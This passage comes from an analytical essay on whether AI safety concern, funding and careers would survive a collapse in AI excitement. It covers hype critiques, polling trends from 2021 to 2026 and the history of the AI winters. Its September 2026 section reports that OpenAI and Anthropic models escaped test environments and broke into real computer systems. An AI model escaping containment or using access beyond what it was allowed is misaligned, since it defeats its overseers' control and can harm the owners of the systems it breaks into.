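2. This vagueness helps promoters, because investors with quite different hopes can all support the same project.
3. Stories about salvation and stories about extinction both make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable.
4. Executives who tell the frightening stories appear to be responsible guardians of the technology, which strengthens their claim to control it.
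5. Attention and money therefore go to imagined disasters instead of bias, lost jobs and the environmental costs of AI.

One of his examples is Altman, who warned the US Senate about the dangers of advanced AI in May 2023. Altman had also co-founded Worldcoin, a company that presented its identity and payment system as a foundation for sharing the benefits and control of AI, so he was both warning the public about a problem and offering a solution.

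LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine technical terms that sound as if they mean more than they do. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but researchers often measure something much narrower, such as how well a model follows the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Speakers can benefit from the grander meaning and fall back on the narrow one if anyone objects. LaCroix et al. argue that this can happen without any intention to deceive, because companies, journalists and funders all reward the exciting interpretation. If they are right, the narrow engineering might survive a slump because companies need it for their products, while donors might withdraw money they had given for the grander aim.

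*The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) goes further, claiming that everyone who predicts extinction has something to sell. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes the more limited complaint that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons, while executives grow rich. Her complaint could be fair even if the danger of extinction were real.

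Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a vague and distant timeline protects AGI from disappointment, since promoters can always move the date. His theory of deep hype therefore predicts that the warnings would survive a slump rather than collapse with the boom, although he thinks they do not deserve to survive.

The *AI 2027* forecasters do not fit this theory well. They published numbers that others could check, graded their forecasts, and moved their dates earlier as well as later. Promoters protecting a vague promise would have avoided all three. However, the forecasters did the grading themselves, and forecasts of superintelligence are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores. The paper's claim that AGI often attracts money without tangible progress has also become less convincing since 2025, given how much AI now speeds up AI research.

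### The case that safety research has its own footing

Defenders of this answer separate the argument for concern from the current state of the industry. Developers cannot reliably predict how a trained model will act in new situations. Someone will probably eventually build systems more capable than people, and such systems could do enormous harm if they pursued the wrong aims. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and finding a way may take many years. None of these premises depends on share prices or a particular decade. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the case "isn't about imminence".

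The field's history partly supports the view that AI safety research doesn't depend on hype. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 under another name, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument about AI risk to a wide audience, came out in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. The early researchers had little money and no impressive chatbots to point to. By 2014, however, companies were already competing to hire specialists in neural networks.

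Many of them also expected AGI to take a long time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled that people in AI used to think AGI was many decades away, while most estimates now range from a few years to 20 years. Someone who moved their estimate from 2030 to 2040 would still expect AGI sooner than the people who started the field did. Toner thinks many people should be working on the problem even if AGI is only possible within 30 years.

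The people interviewed in late 2025 behaved as this answer predicts. Most told Obsolete that they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and some were relieved. They regarded talk of a bubble as a minor obstacle and remained committed to the work. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse, so he shared some of the insiders' worry about politics, but he did not doubt the danger himself.

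### Concern among people with nothing to sell

If warnings are a sales technique, they should come mainly from people who profit when others think AI is powerful. Many do come from company executives, and the critics explain those well. They have more trouble explaining warnings from people who gain nothing from AI sales or who have given up a position in the industry.

Some of the best examples of people warning about AI for reasons other than promoting it are in an article that argues for the critics' side. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed on the public. But it also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In September 2026 a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and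 OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Neither man had to leave his company to promote AI. Also in September 2026, *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine with no obvious reason to promote technology companies, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

Some people who stand to profit greatly from AI reject the warnings, including the venture capitalists Sacks and Marc Andreessen. Andreessen has written that slowing AI down would cause deaths. If fear of extinction were simply good for business, investors would have little reason to attack it.

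Ball answers that industry leaders have come to believe their own myth. Bender and colleagues think policymakers who should know better have fallen for a story from technology companies. Both explanations are possible, since people do absorb ideas from powerful industries. But a theory that counts a company's warning as marketing and an outsider's warning as the result of marketing can fit almost any warning. It needs some independent evidence of influence, such as outsiders repeating a company's claims without examining them.

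Wennerberg (2026) takes a middle position in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* He assumes that safety researchers are sincere but does not judge whether they are right. The technology critic Paris Marx, by contrast, regards the apocalypse as a science-fiction story that makes AI products look powerful. Neither sincerity nor self-interest shows whether a person's claims about AI's dangers are correct. The critics' strongest point is therefore that the evidence is thin. Assessing that point requires examining how AI systems behave in tests and in use, which is part of what safety researchers study.

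Safety researchers also have a financial interest, because their salaries depend on funders who believe AI is dangerous. This applies much less to those who began when the field had hardly any paid jobs. It may apply more to people who joined during the boom, whose behaviour in a slump is also the hardest to predict.

### Whether funders would follow the argument

The insiders and the defenders of the research mostly agree that the argument for concern would still hold after a crash. They disagree about whether the funding would continue, which depends on more than whether the argument is sound. Donors have other causes to choose from, politicians respond to voters, and both may put off acting on a sound argument about 2040.

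Pandemic preparedness shows how this can happen. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, governments promised money while the public was frightened and then lost interest, though nobody had refuted the case for preparedness. This has happened so often that public health officials speak of a cycle of panic and neglect. AI safety has not yet had a disaster on that scale to make its case memorable.

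The 2025 interviews are weak evidence about funders. The interviewer chose some of the movement's most prominent figures, who have built careers and reputations on the problem, and probably would not have included someone who had lost interest and taken another job. The interviews show that leaders can remain committed through a few months of bad publicity, but not whether a donor whose wealth had halved would renew a grant, or whether a 24-year-old would still choose the field.

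Support may also be narrower than the recent attention suggests. At a talk by Marx, Wennerberg asked why people protesting against data centers had so little to do with people worried about extinction, and the audience laughed. In his experience, few people outside a small community in and around San Francisco take the extinction warnings seriously. This is one person's impression, not survey evidence, but if he is right, much of the public would not defend safety funding when donors and officials lost interest.

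Safety advocates can influence this in advance. Some of the insiders worry that colleagues who talk up what AI will do in the next year or two make the whole case appear to depend on those predictions. But in December 2026, many advocates believe that very little time remains. Saying so may win them support now and lose it later, while playing it down would mislead people about what they think.

### What would tell the answers apart

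Each position implies something different about concern, money and people after excitement about AI has fallen.

| | Worried insiders | Critics | Defenders of an independent footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Researchers stay worried, but politicians and the public lose interest | Warnings fade when companies have less to sell, or promoters move the date (deep hype) | People who know the argument stay worried and change their dates as evidence comes in |
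| Money | Falls sharply, even if the danger has not | Falls with investment in AI | Falls less than investment in AI, because committed donors stay |
| People | Leave because jobs disappear | Leave for the next fashionable subject | The early core stays, and most losses are among recent recruits |

Continued concern would be weak evidence for either answer, because it could come from deep hype or from reasons independent of hype. How forecasters changed their predicted dates and why people left the field would be more informative. It would support the insiders' view if a researcher who lost a grant still applied for safety jobs, and the critics' view if a researcher turned down a safety job because the problem no longer seemed interesting.

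Timing can also mislead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people reconsidered how soon to expect powerful AI after METR's report on Anthropic, though many sceptics remained. Concern and excitement rose together that month, but this is not evidence that one caused the other, since a report of faster progress is a good reason for both. The most useful periods to study are those in which excitement fell while the technology kept improving. The disappointment over GPT-5 came close, but it lasted only months, so many grants would not have come up for renewal in that time. The AI winters lasted for years, but hardly any safety research existed then.

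## Whether concern about AI danger has followed excitement about AI

Journalists and a few computer scientists were already writing about the dangers of AI during the AI winters, and their writing covers several booms and slumps. Polls about AI began much later, but pollsters surveyed Americans before and after the disappointment of 2025, and again during a sudden rise in alarm in September 2026.

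Excitement about AI can mean attention or enthusiasm. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Americans have read more about AI and liked it less, so concern can follow attention without following enthusiasm.

### Thirty years of newspaper articles

The longest record comes from Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and picked out the just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, three paid online workers rated how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked any specific hopes and fears it expressed, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or loss of human control.

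Coverage of AI fell after 1987, as the second AI winter began, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. Worry about AI's effect on jobs and hope for its use in healthcare also grew. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined. So when excitement collapsed, journalists wrote less about AI, and a larger share of their articles was about its failure to work.

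### The share of worried articles and the number of them

A rising share of worried articles does not mean that readers come across the worry more often. Suppose one newspaper's coverage changed like this:

| | Articles about AI | Articles that voice fear of losing control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boom | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Slump | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Second boom | 500 | 25 | 5% |

In the slump, the share of the newspaper's AI articles that express worry rises, although the number of these articles falls. In the second boom, the share stays the same, but the newspaper prints more than twelve times as many worried articles. The share indicates how worried people are when they write about AI, but the number of articles probably matters more for recruiting researchers and putting pressure on politicians, because it indicates how often the public encounters the worry.

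The number of articles warning about AI will rise in almost any boom, because newspapers print more articles about AI of every kind. If that number had followed excitement, it would therefore be weak evidence against the warnings. The tripling that Fast and Horvitz found is more informative because it concerns the share of AI articles that express fear of losing control, which means that this fear grew faster than coverage of AI did.

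However, their data are too sparse to show what happened to the share during the winter. The workers marked only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, all from one newspaper. That is fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could change the result for a quiet year. Fast and Horvitz also accepted a label if just one of the three workers chose it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, roughly one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases.

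The long-term rise is better supported than the yearly changes. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and applied it to posts from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a discussion website, where fear of losing control followed a similar course. The newspaper's archive has almost nothing to count for the AI winter of the mid-1970s. It has only 40 article summaries from before 1986 that mention AI, and the earliest is from 1977.

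### Researchers who worried early

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic warning in 1965, when hopes for AI were high. He argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good was mainly an enthusiast at the time. He thought human survival depended on building the machine soon, and he expected it before the end of the century. By 1998 it had not arrived, but he had become more worried and suspected it would lead to human extinction.

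Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, during the first AI winter. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He argued that some decisions, such as a judge's, require human understanding and that people should not hand them to computers even if computers could make them. This danger did not depend on AI being powerful, so the slump did little to weaken his case.

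In the 1980s, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility opposed American plans to rely on computers for missile defence and decisions about nuclear war, warning that the software would be unreliable. Its members thought AI was less capable than its promoters claimed, so disappointment with AI supported their warning.

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni wrote *The First Law of Robotics* in 1994, a year before newspaper coverage of AI reached its lowest point. They asked how to stop a software agent from doing harm while it carries out an instruction. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, might delete files that its user needs. They gave the agent's planning program conditions that it must not disturb, or must restore when it finishes. This is recognizably alignment research, done when AI was out of fashion. But Etzioni was not an early believer in AI catastrophe, and he later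 became a prominent critic of warnings about superintelligence.

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the newspaper study, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and set up a panel of researchers to discuss AI's long-term effects. The panel met at Asilomar in California in early 2009. Most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, but they wanted more research on keeping complex systems under control. The New York Times reported the discussion on its front page that summer, and its coverage of AI began to climb a few months later. Fast and Horvitz also mention the revival of neural networks at about that time, and they say the cause of the rise is unclear. In this case some of the concern came before the excitement and may have contributed to it.

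These examples are few, and people remember them partly because the subject later became important. Still, they show that researchers kept worrying about AI in quiet years. Except at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they worried mostly about the limited systems they already had. Fears about machines more intelligent than people got more attention during booms.

During the neural network revival, the researchers most excited about AI were often the least worried about it. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell publicly warned about superintelligent AI. Many leaders of the revival dismissed such fears, including Andrew Ng, who compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

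### What polls show since 2021

Fast and Horvitz's newspaper data end in 2016. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo of newspaper headlines before and after the release of ChatGPT. Newspapers ran more stories about AI after the release, and the headlines became more negative. That study covers only one turning point, so polls are the better guide to the years since.

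The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share who feel more excited than concerned halved, from 18 to 9 percent. Almost all of the growth in concern came between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and summer 2023. Pew changed its question after 2021, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), but it used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so the change in wording does not explain the jump.

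Wording matters more when comparing different polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a neutral answer when one is offered. But in all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

Since 2021, the public's concern about AI has not depended on its enthusiasm. One reason may be that, according to Brauner and colleagues, people commonly see fewer benefits in a technology they consider risky. Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, expect both great danger and great benefits.

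Pew's question covers concerns ranging from cheating at school to surveillance, but YouGov, a polling company, asks directly how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov first put the question to 20,810 adults in April 2023 and repeated it that November (YouGov 2023). MarketingProfs, a trade website, reported the late 2024 result. The later figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *AI* (2026).

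| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The share of Americans worried about extinction from AI fell by ten points between early 2023 and late 2024, even though investors were excited and the technology was improving. In 2024, Nvidia's share price more than doubled and companies released the first reasoning models.

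Part of the fall may come from where the extinction question appeared. YouGov's April 2023 poll had only three questions, while its spring 2026 survey put the extinction question after at least 29 others, and earlier questions can influence later answers. The fall may also have occurred partly because warnings were unusually prominent in April 2023, weeks after a widely publicized open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

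Britain had a similar surge that year. YouGov (2023), which had been asking the question for six years, reported a 10-point rise in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. People had just seen what ChatGPT could do, and senior figures in AI had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The poll cannot show which had more effect.

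### The lull after GPT-5

In August 2025, disappointment with GPT-5 coincided with growing talk of a bubble. Sam Altman said that investors were overexcited. MIT researchers claimed in a widely shared report that 95 percent of companies' generative AI projects had produced no measurable return, and technology shares dipped. The interviews with safety advocates that Obsolete described appeared in a package of articles called "Hype Correction". The White House advisers Sacks and Krishnan also dismissed fears of imminent AGI at this time.

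Public concern did not fall then, as it should have if it depended on excitement. YouGov found 43 percent of Americans concerned about extinction in June 2025 and 45 percent the following spring, a change well within the margin of error. Pew's measure of general concern went from 50 to 52 percent over roughly the same period. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose ten points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 64 percent.

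These polls came before and after the lull, so they would miss a drop in concern that lasted only a few months. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did survey Americans about a week after GPT-5's release, asking them to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Sixteen percent chose AI or robots, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war and 34 percent for climate change. This shows how AI ranked among other fears, but a single survey cannot show whether concern was rising or falling.

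Warnings also continued during the lull. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The next month, thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Public concern apparently survived several months of disappointment, but many people were still working to sustain it. In a longer slump, advocates might have less money for campaigns, and publishers might be less interested in their books.

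### The alarm of September 2026

A year later the mood was very different. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real computer systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation. His accusations against the two companies reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

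Other insiders agreed with Coxon or had doubts of their own. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wondered publicly for the first time whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot, 2026, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development. Within a week, TIME published Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), about growing alarm in the industry.

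Polls later that month found widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is far above YouGov's 45 percent in the spring, but agreeing that AI "could potentially threaten" survival is easier than worrying that it will end the human race. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported another high figure. Neither source gives an earlier result from the same question for comparison.

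Quinnipiac found little change on questions it had asked before. Fifty-three percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent), even though the summer's incidents had involved AI agents.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had lived through the same technical progress and stock market boom, so neither alone can explain why only liberals became more worried. The two groups may have heard different warnings or trusted different people. Liberals' concern could also have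 risen at any time in those three years, not only during the alarm.

People were alarmed about AI but still expected good things from it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes the same mixture. Among Democrats, 53 percent considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

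### Excitement, capability or warnings

The September alarm cannot show which of these factors causes concern, because all of them were present at once. AI was improving quickly, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, models had broken into outside systems, and a researcher had resigned in protest. Some of the factors also overlap, since a break-in by an AI model is both an incident and a demonstration of capability. The incidents had been public for weeks before Coxon resigned, so a poll taken in late August could have helped separate their effect from that of his resignation.

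The earlier years are more useful. Public concern about extinction fell in 2024, when investors were excited, and did not fall during the lull, when they were less excited. This is fairly good evidence that concern does not simply follow excitement.

Concern about AI danger does not follow capability closely either, perhaps because most people have only a rough idea of what AI can do. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 34 percent thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and only 37 percent thought it would be in ten years. People who expect so little progress are unlikely to change their minds when a new model does well on a benchmark. They may notice a product they can try, as in 2023, or a warning from someone who has seen the research firsthand.

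People inside the industry seem to respond more directly to what AI can do. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Coxon wrote that AI was advancing in hacking, scientific fields and its ability to gain power and resources, and that progress was not slowing.

These cases suggest that progress alarms some insiders, who then alarm part of the public. If so, the warnings would be more likely to continue through a crash in valuations than through a long stall in capabilities, when researchers would have less new evidence to report and fewer reasons to resign. But the pattern comes from a handful of episodes in one country, and no poll has yet tracked public concern through a stall.

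Even steady public concern may do little to protect safety research. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the summer of 2026. In it, 27 percent thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A politician who ignored the danger would therefore have lost few votes, which may be why the White House advisers could dismiss it so easily in 2025 while public concern stayed about the same.

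## What the AI winters did to funding and careers

Polls can show whether people stay worried about a technology, but not whether research on it stays funded. Sponsors have withdrawn from AI research several times since the 1960s, and surviving documents often show who decided and why. The cuts were usually narrower than the word "winter" suggests, and many researchers found other ways to continue their work.

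### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first large funding cut was in machine translation. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and in January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a small set of Russian sentences into English. For about a decade, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for research on systems that could translate any text.

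In April 1964 a joint group from the three agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The committee heard evidence from active researchers, but none of its members were active researchers themselves.

*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) explains that much depended on how the committee chose at the start to judge machine translation. The committee recognized that an agency could fund research because the subject was intellectually challenging and relevant to its work, or because the results might soon save money or meet a practical need. It judged machine translation only by the second reason, and found no unmet need. The government had no vacant posts for translators, and one federal service was using about 300 of its 4,000 contract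 translators in an average month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mainly because people had to correct the output, while outside contractors could deliver one in as little as 65.

After the ALPAC report came out in November 1966, the American government largely stopped funding machine translation for about twenty years. The size of the loss is less clear. *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the report published by the National Academies, puts spending at about $20 million over ten years, more than the government paid for translation in a year. Hutchins went through the itemized list and thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer for American research on machine translation. The $20 million includes almost $1.4 million for a linguistics project that even people at the time did not count as machine translation, and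 $59,000 for the ALPAC committee itself. It also includes nearly $12 million from the armed forces with no named recipients, much of which probably paid for computer equipment.

Some projects had closed before the report. Those at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown's, which the committee criticized by name, had received no money since 1963. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Comparing funding just before and just after 1966 would therefore miss the earlier and later losses.

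Pierce added a statement to the report urging the NSF to support computational linguistics on a fairly large scale, and distinguished it from automatic translation. This gave researchers a respectable name for related work when, according to Hutchins, an interest in machine translation was almost shameful.

### Military money and the Lighthill report

The main American sponsor of AI in the 1960s was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). It gave most of its AI money to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or fixed deliverables. In 1969 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Defense Department from funding research with no direct relation to a military function. Congress acted because of concern about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, not because of AI's performance.

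In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh dates the explicit limit on ARPA to 1973. In those years the agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and began to ask for a more direct military justification. Responsibility for basic research moved toward the NSF, which had until then made few grants for computing research.

Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives the usual dates for DARPA's cutbacks to academic AI, 1973 and 1974. The best-known cut was to a speech recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year. By the usual account, DARPA thought researchers had promised a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, and ended the contract when they could not deliver one.

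In Britain, the funding cut began with a dispute over one laboratory. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh was the country's most important center for AI, and Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The Science Research Council, which funded the work, asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. His survey, which took him two months, is the first part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies from other scientists.

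Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters.
- B was the building of robots that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, which supporters defended as a bridge between A and C.
- C was the use of computers to model the brain and the mind.

Lighthill found respectable progress in automation (A) and brain modelling (C), despite many disappointed hopes. He thought that the bridge between them (B) had produced little and that nobody had given good reasons for working on it. Because only B connected the other two, his argument implied that there was no single field called AI for the council to fund, and that automation could go to the engineers and brain models to the biologists.

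John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject and cited no specific papers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's correspondence and found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report. He also traces the verdict to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report to justify taking money away from Michie.

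British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Large-scale support returned after a review in September 1982, this time for "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", as part of a national computing programme called Alvey. That autumn, Lighthill wrote to the council that AI at Edinburgh was flourishing and that Michie had accepted early retirement. Lighthill had good reason to view his report's effects favourably, but a computer scientist and a mathematician who reviewed the field that year also recommended giving Edinburgh more staff and better facilities.

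### The dispute over the 1970s

Haigh denies that these events amounted to a winter. SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500. Membership therefore grew by about 19 percent a year before the supposed winter and 23 percent a year during what most accounts treat as its worst part. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

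Haigh thinks the story of an AI winter came from the laboratories that DARPA had favoured. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had the most to lose, since most other universities had never had a large DARPA contract. Researchers and graduates from those three later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

Society membership is a weak measure of paid research, though, because a programmer who was just curious about AI could join SIGART. Haigh presents his figures as a first step and gives no total for research funding in those years. His evidence makes a general collapse of interest very unlikely, but funding could still have fallen sharply at the places that had received most of it. AI also lost prestige within computer science. Four AI researchers won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, between 1969 and 1975, but no others did until 1994.

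The growth in teaching probably explains part of the difference between money and membership. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The ACM's 1978 model curriculum included an AI elective, and seven AI textbooks had come out since 1971. Teaching gave AI a second source of support, since lecturers' salaries did not depend on DARPA's view of robotics or on the field's promises.

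### The warning of 1984

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with specialists. The example in almost every textbook was XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each computer ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates of around $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985 alone.

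Governments also funded AI, partly from fear of Japan, which had announced a project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress that it would have direct military uses, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel discussed what would happen if AI disappointed people. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case five years away, which he thought unlikely and said some people called the "AI Winter". Autonomous vehicles would fail and the Strategic Computing program would collapse, every start-up would close, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

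Roger Schank of Yale explained how an AI winter could come about. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they were staffing the groups with employees who had read a book on the subject. The groups would produce less than the companies expected. Company presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, far above the DARPA managers who understood the research.

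Schank also thought the boom was already harming science. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, because universities could not match what industry paid. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, was calmer. He said that government funding was hard to start but likely to continue for a time once started, which held true for about three years.

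### The expert systems bust and the end of Strategic Computing

Makers of specialized hardware were among the first to fail. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and Texas Instruments sold costly workstations designed for Lisp, the language of most AI research. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers, and their machines overtook the Lisp machines while costing much less. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Because the cheaper computers could also run AI programs, buyers could abandon Lisp machines without losing faith in AI.

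Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered, and they could not learn, so people had to keep rewriting the rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few companies could afford that. Software firms had hoped to sell "shells", which were expert systems without the rules, but customers found that most of the cost was in collecting the rules.

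Senator follows four leading firms, none of which exists today, though not all of them vanished in the crash. A firm with paying customers could shrink and keep operating long after investors had lost interest in its industry. A British company bought Carnegie Group in 1998, another buyer took over Inference Corporation in 1999, Teknowledge operated until at least 2007, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019.

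Exaggerated claims cannot fully explain the AI winters, though they usually get the blame. The neural network researcher Yann LeCun blames them in a remark that Cummins quotes in *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also went from bold and disputed ideas to university prototypes and then to start-ups. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because customers could use the product without hiring a team of new specialists.

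DARPA's Strategic Computing programme made good progress on speech recognition, but other parts of the programme disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. The agency gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and stopped new spending on AI under the programme in 1988. Its leaders never announced a failure, and Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote the programme's history, conclude that they hid it and turned to high-performance computing. DARPA kept funding computer science, spending roughly an extra $1 billion on computing research in the decade from 1983, but it decided that faster machines were a better investment than machines that could reason.

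Haigh also considers this winter real, but it was not worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and the number of AI publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Who left and who stayed

Companies reacted much faster than universities. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups, and corporate AI groups lost the resources that the AI label had brought them. But Haigh's *Between the Booms*, a column in Communications of the ACM, reports no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that large numbers of established AI professors moved to other subjects. Grants became harder to win, which left fewer places for doctoral students and postdocs.

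The winter probably did the most harm to people at the start of their careers, who are also the hardest to count. Unlike a professor who changes subject, a student who would have written a thesis on AI in 1991 but went to work on databases instead leaves no record of having left the field.

Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The drop in attendance overstates the loss of researchers, because conferences during the boom also attracted salespeople and investors. Schank complained in 1984 that the meeting was becoming a show for venture capitalists.

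AAAI survived the AI winter partly because it had saved money from the good years. Its council's minutes show that it expected $340,000 in interest for 1988, which implies savings of $4 million to $5 million at an interest rate of 7 or 8 percent. But AAAI still had to work out what its field was now for. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls the "identity challenges" of 1993 to 1995, when AAAI tried to get researchers of many kinds to agree on a realistic account of what AI could contribute.

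### The same work under another name

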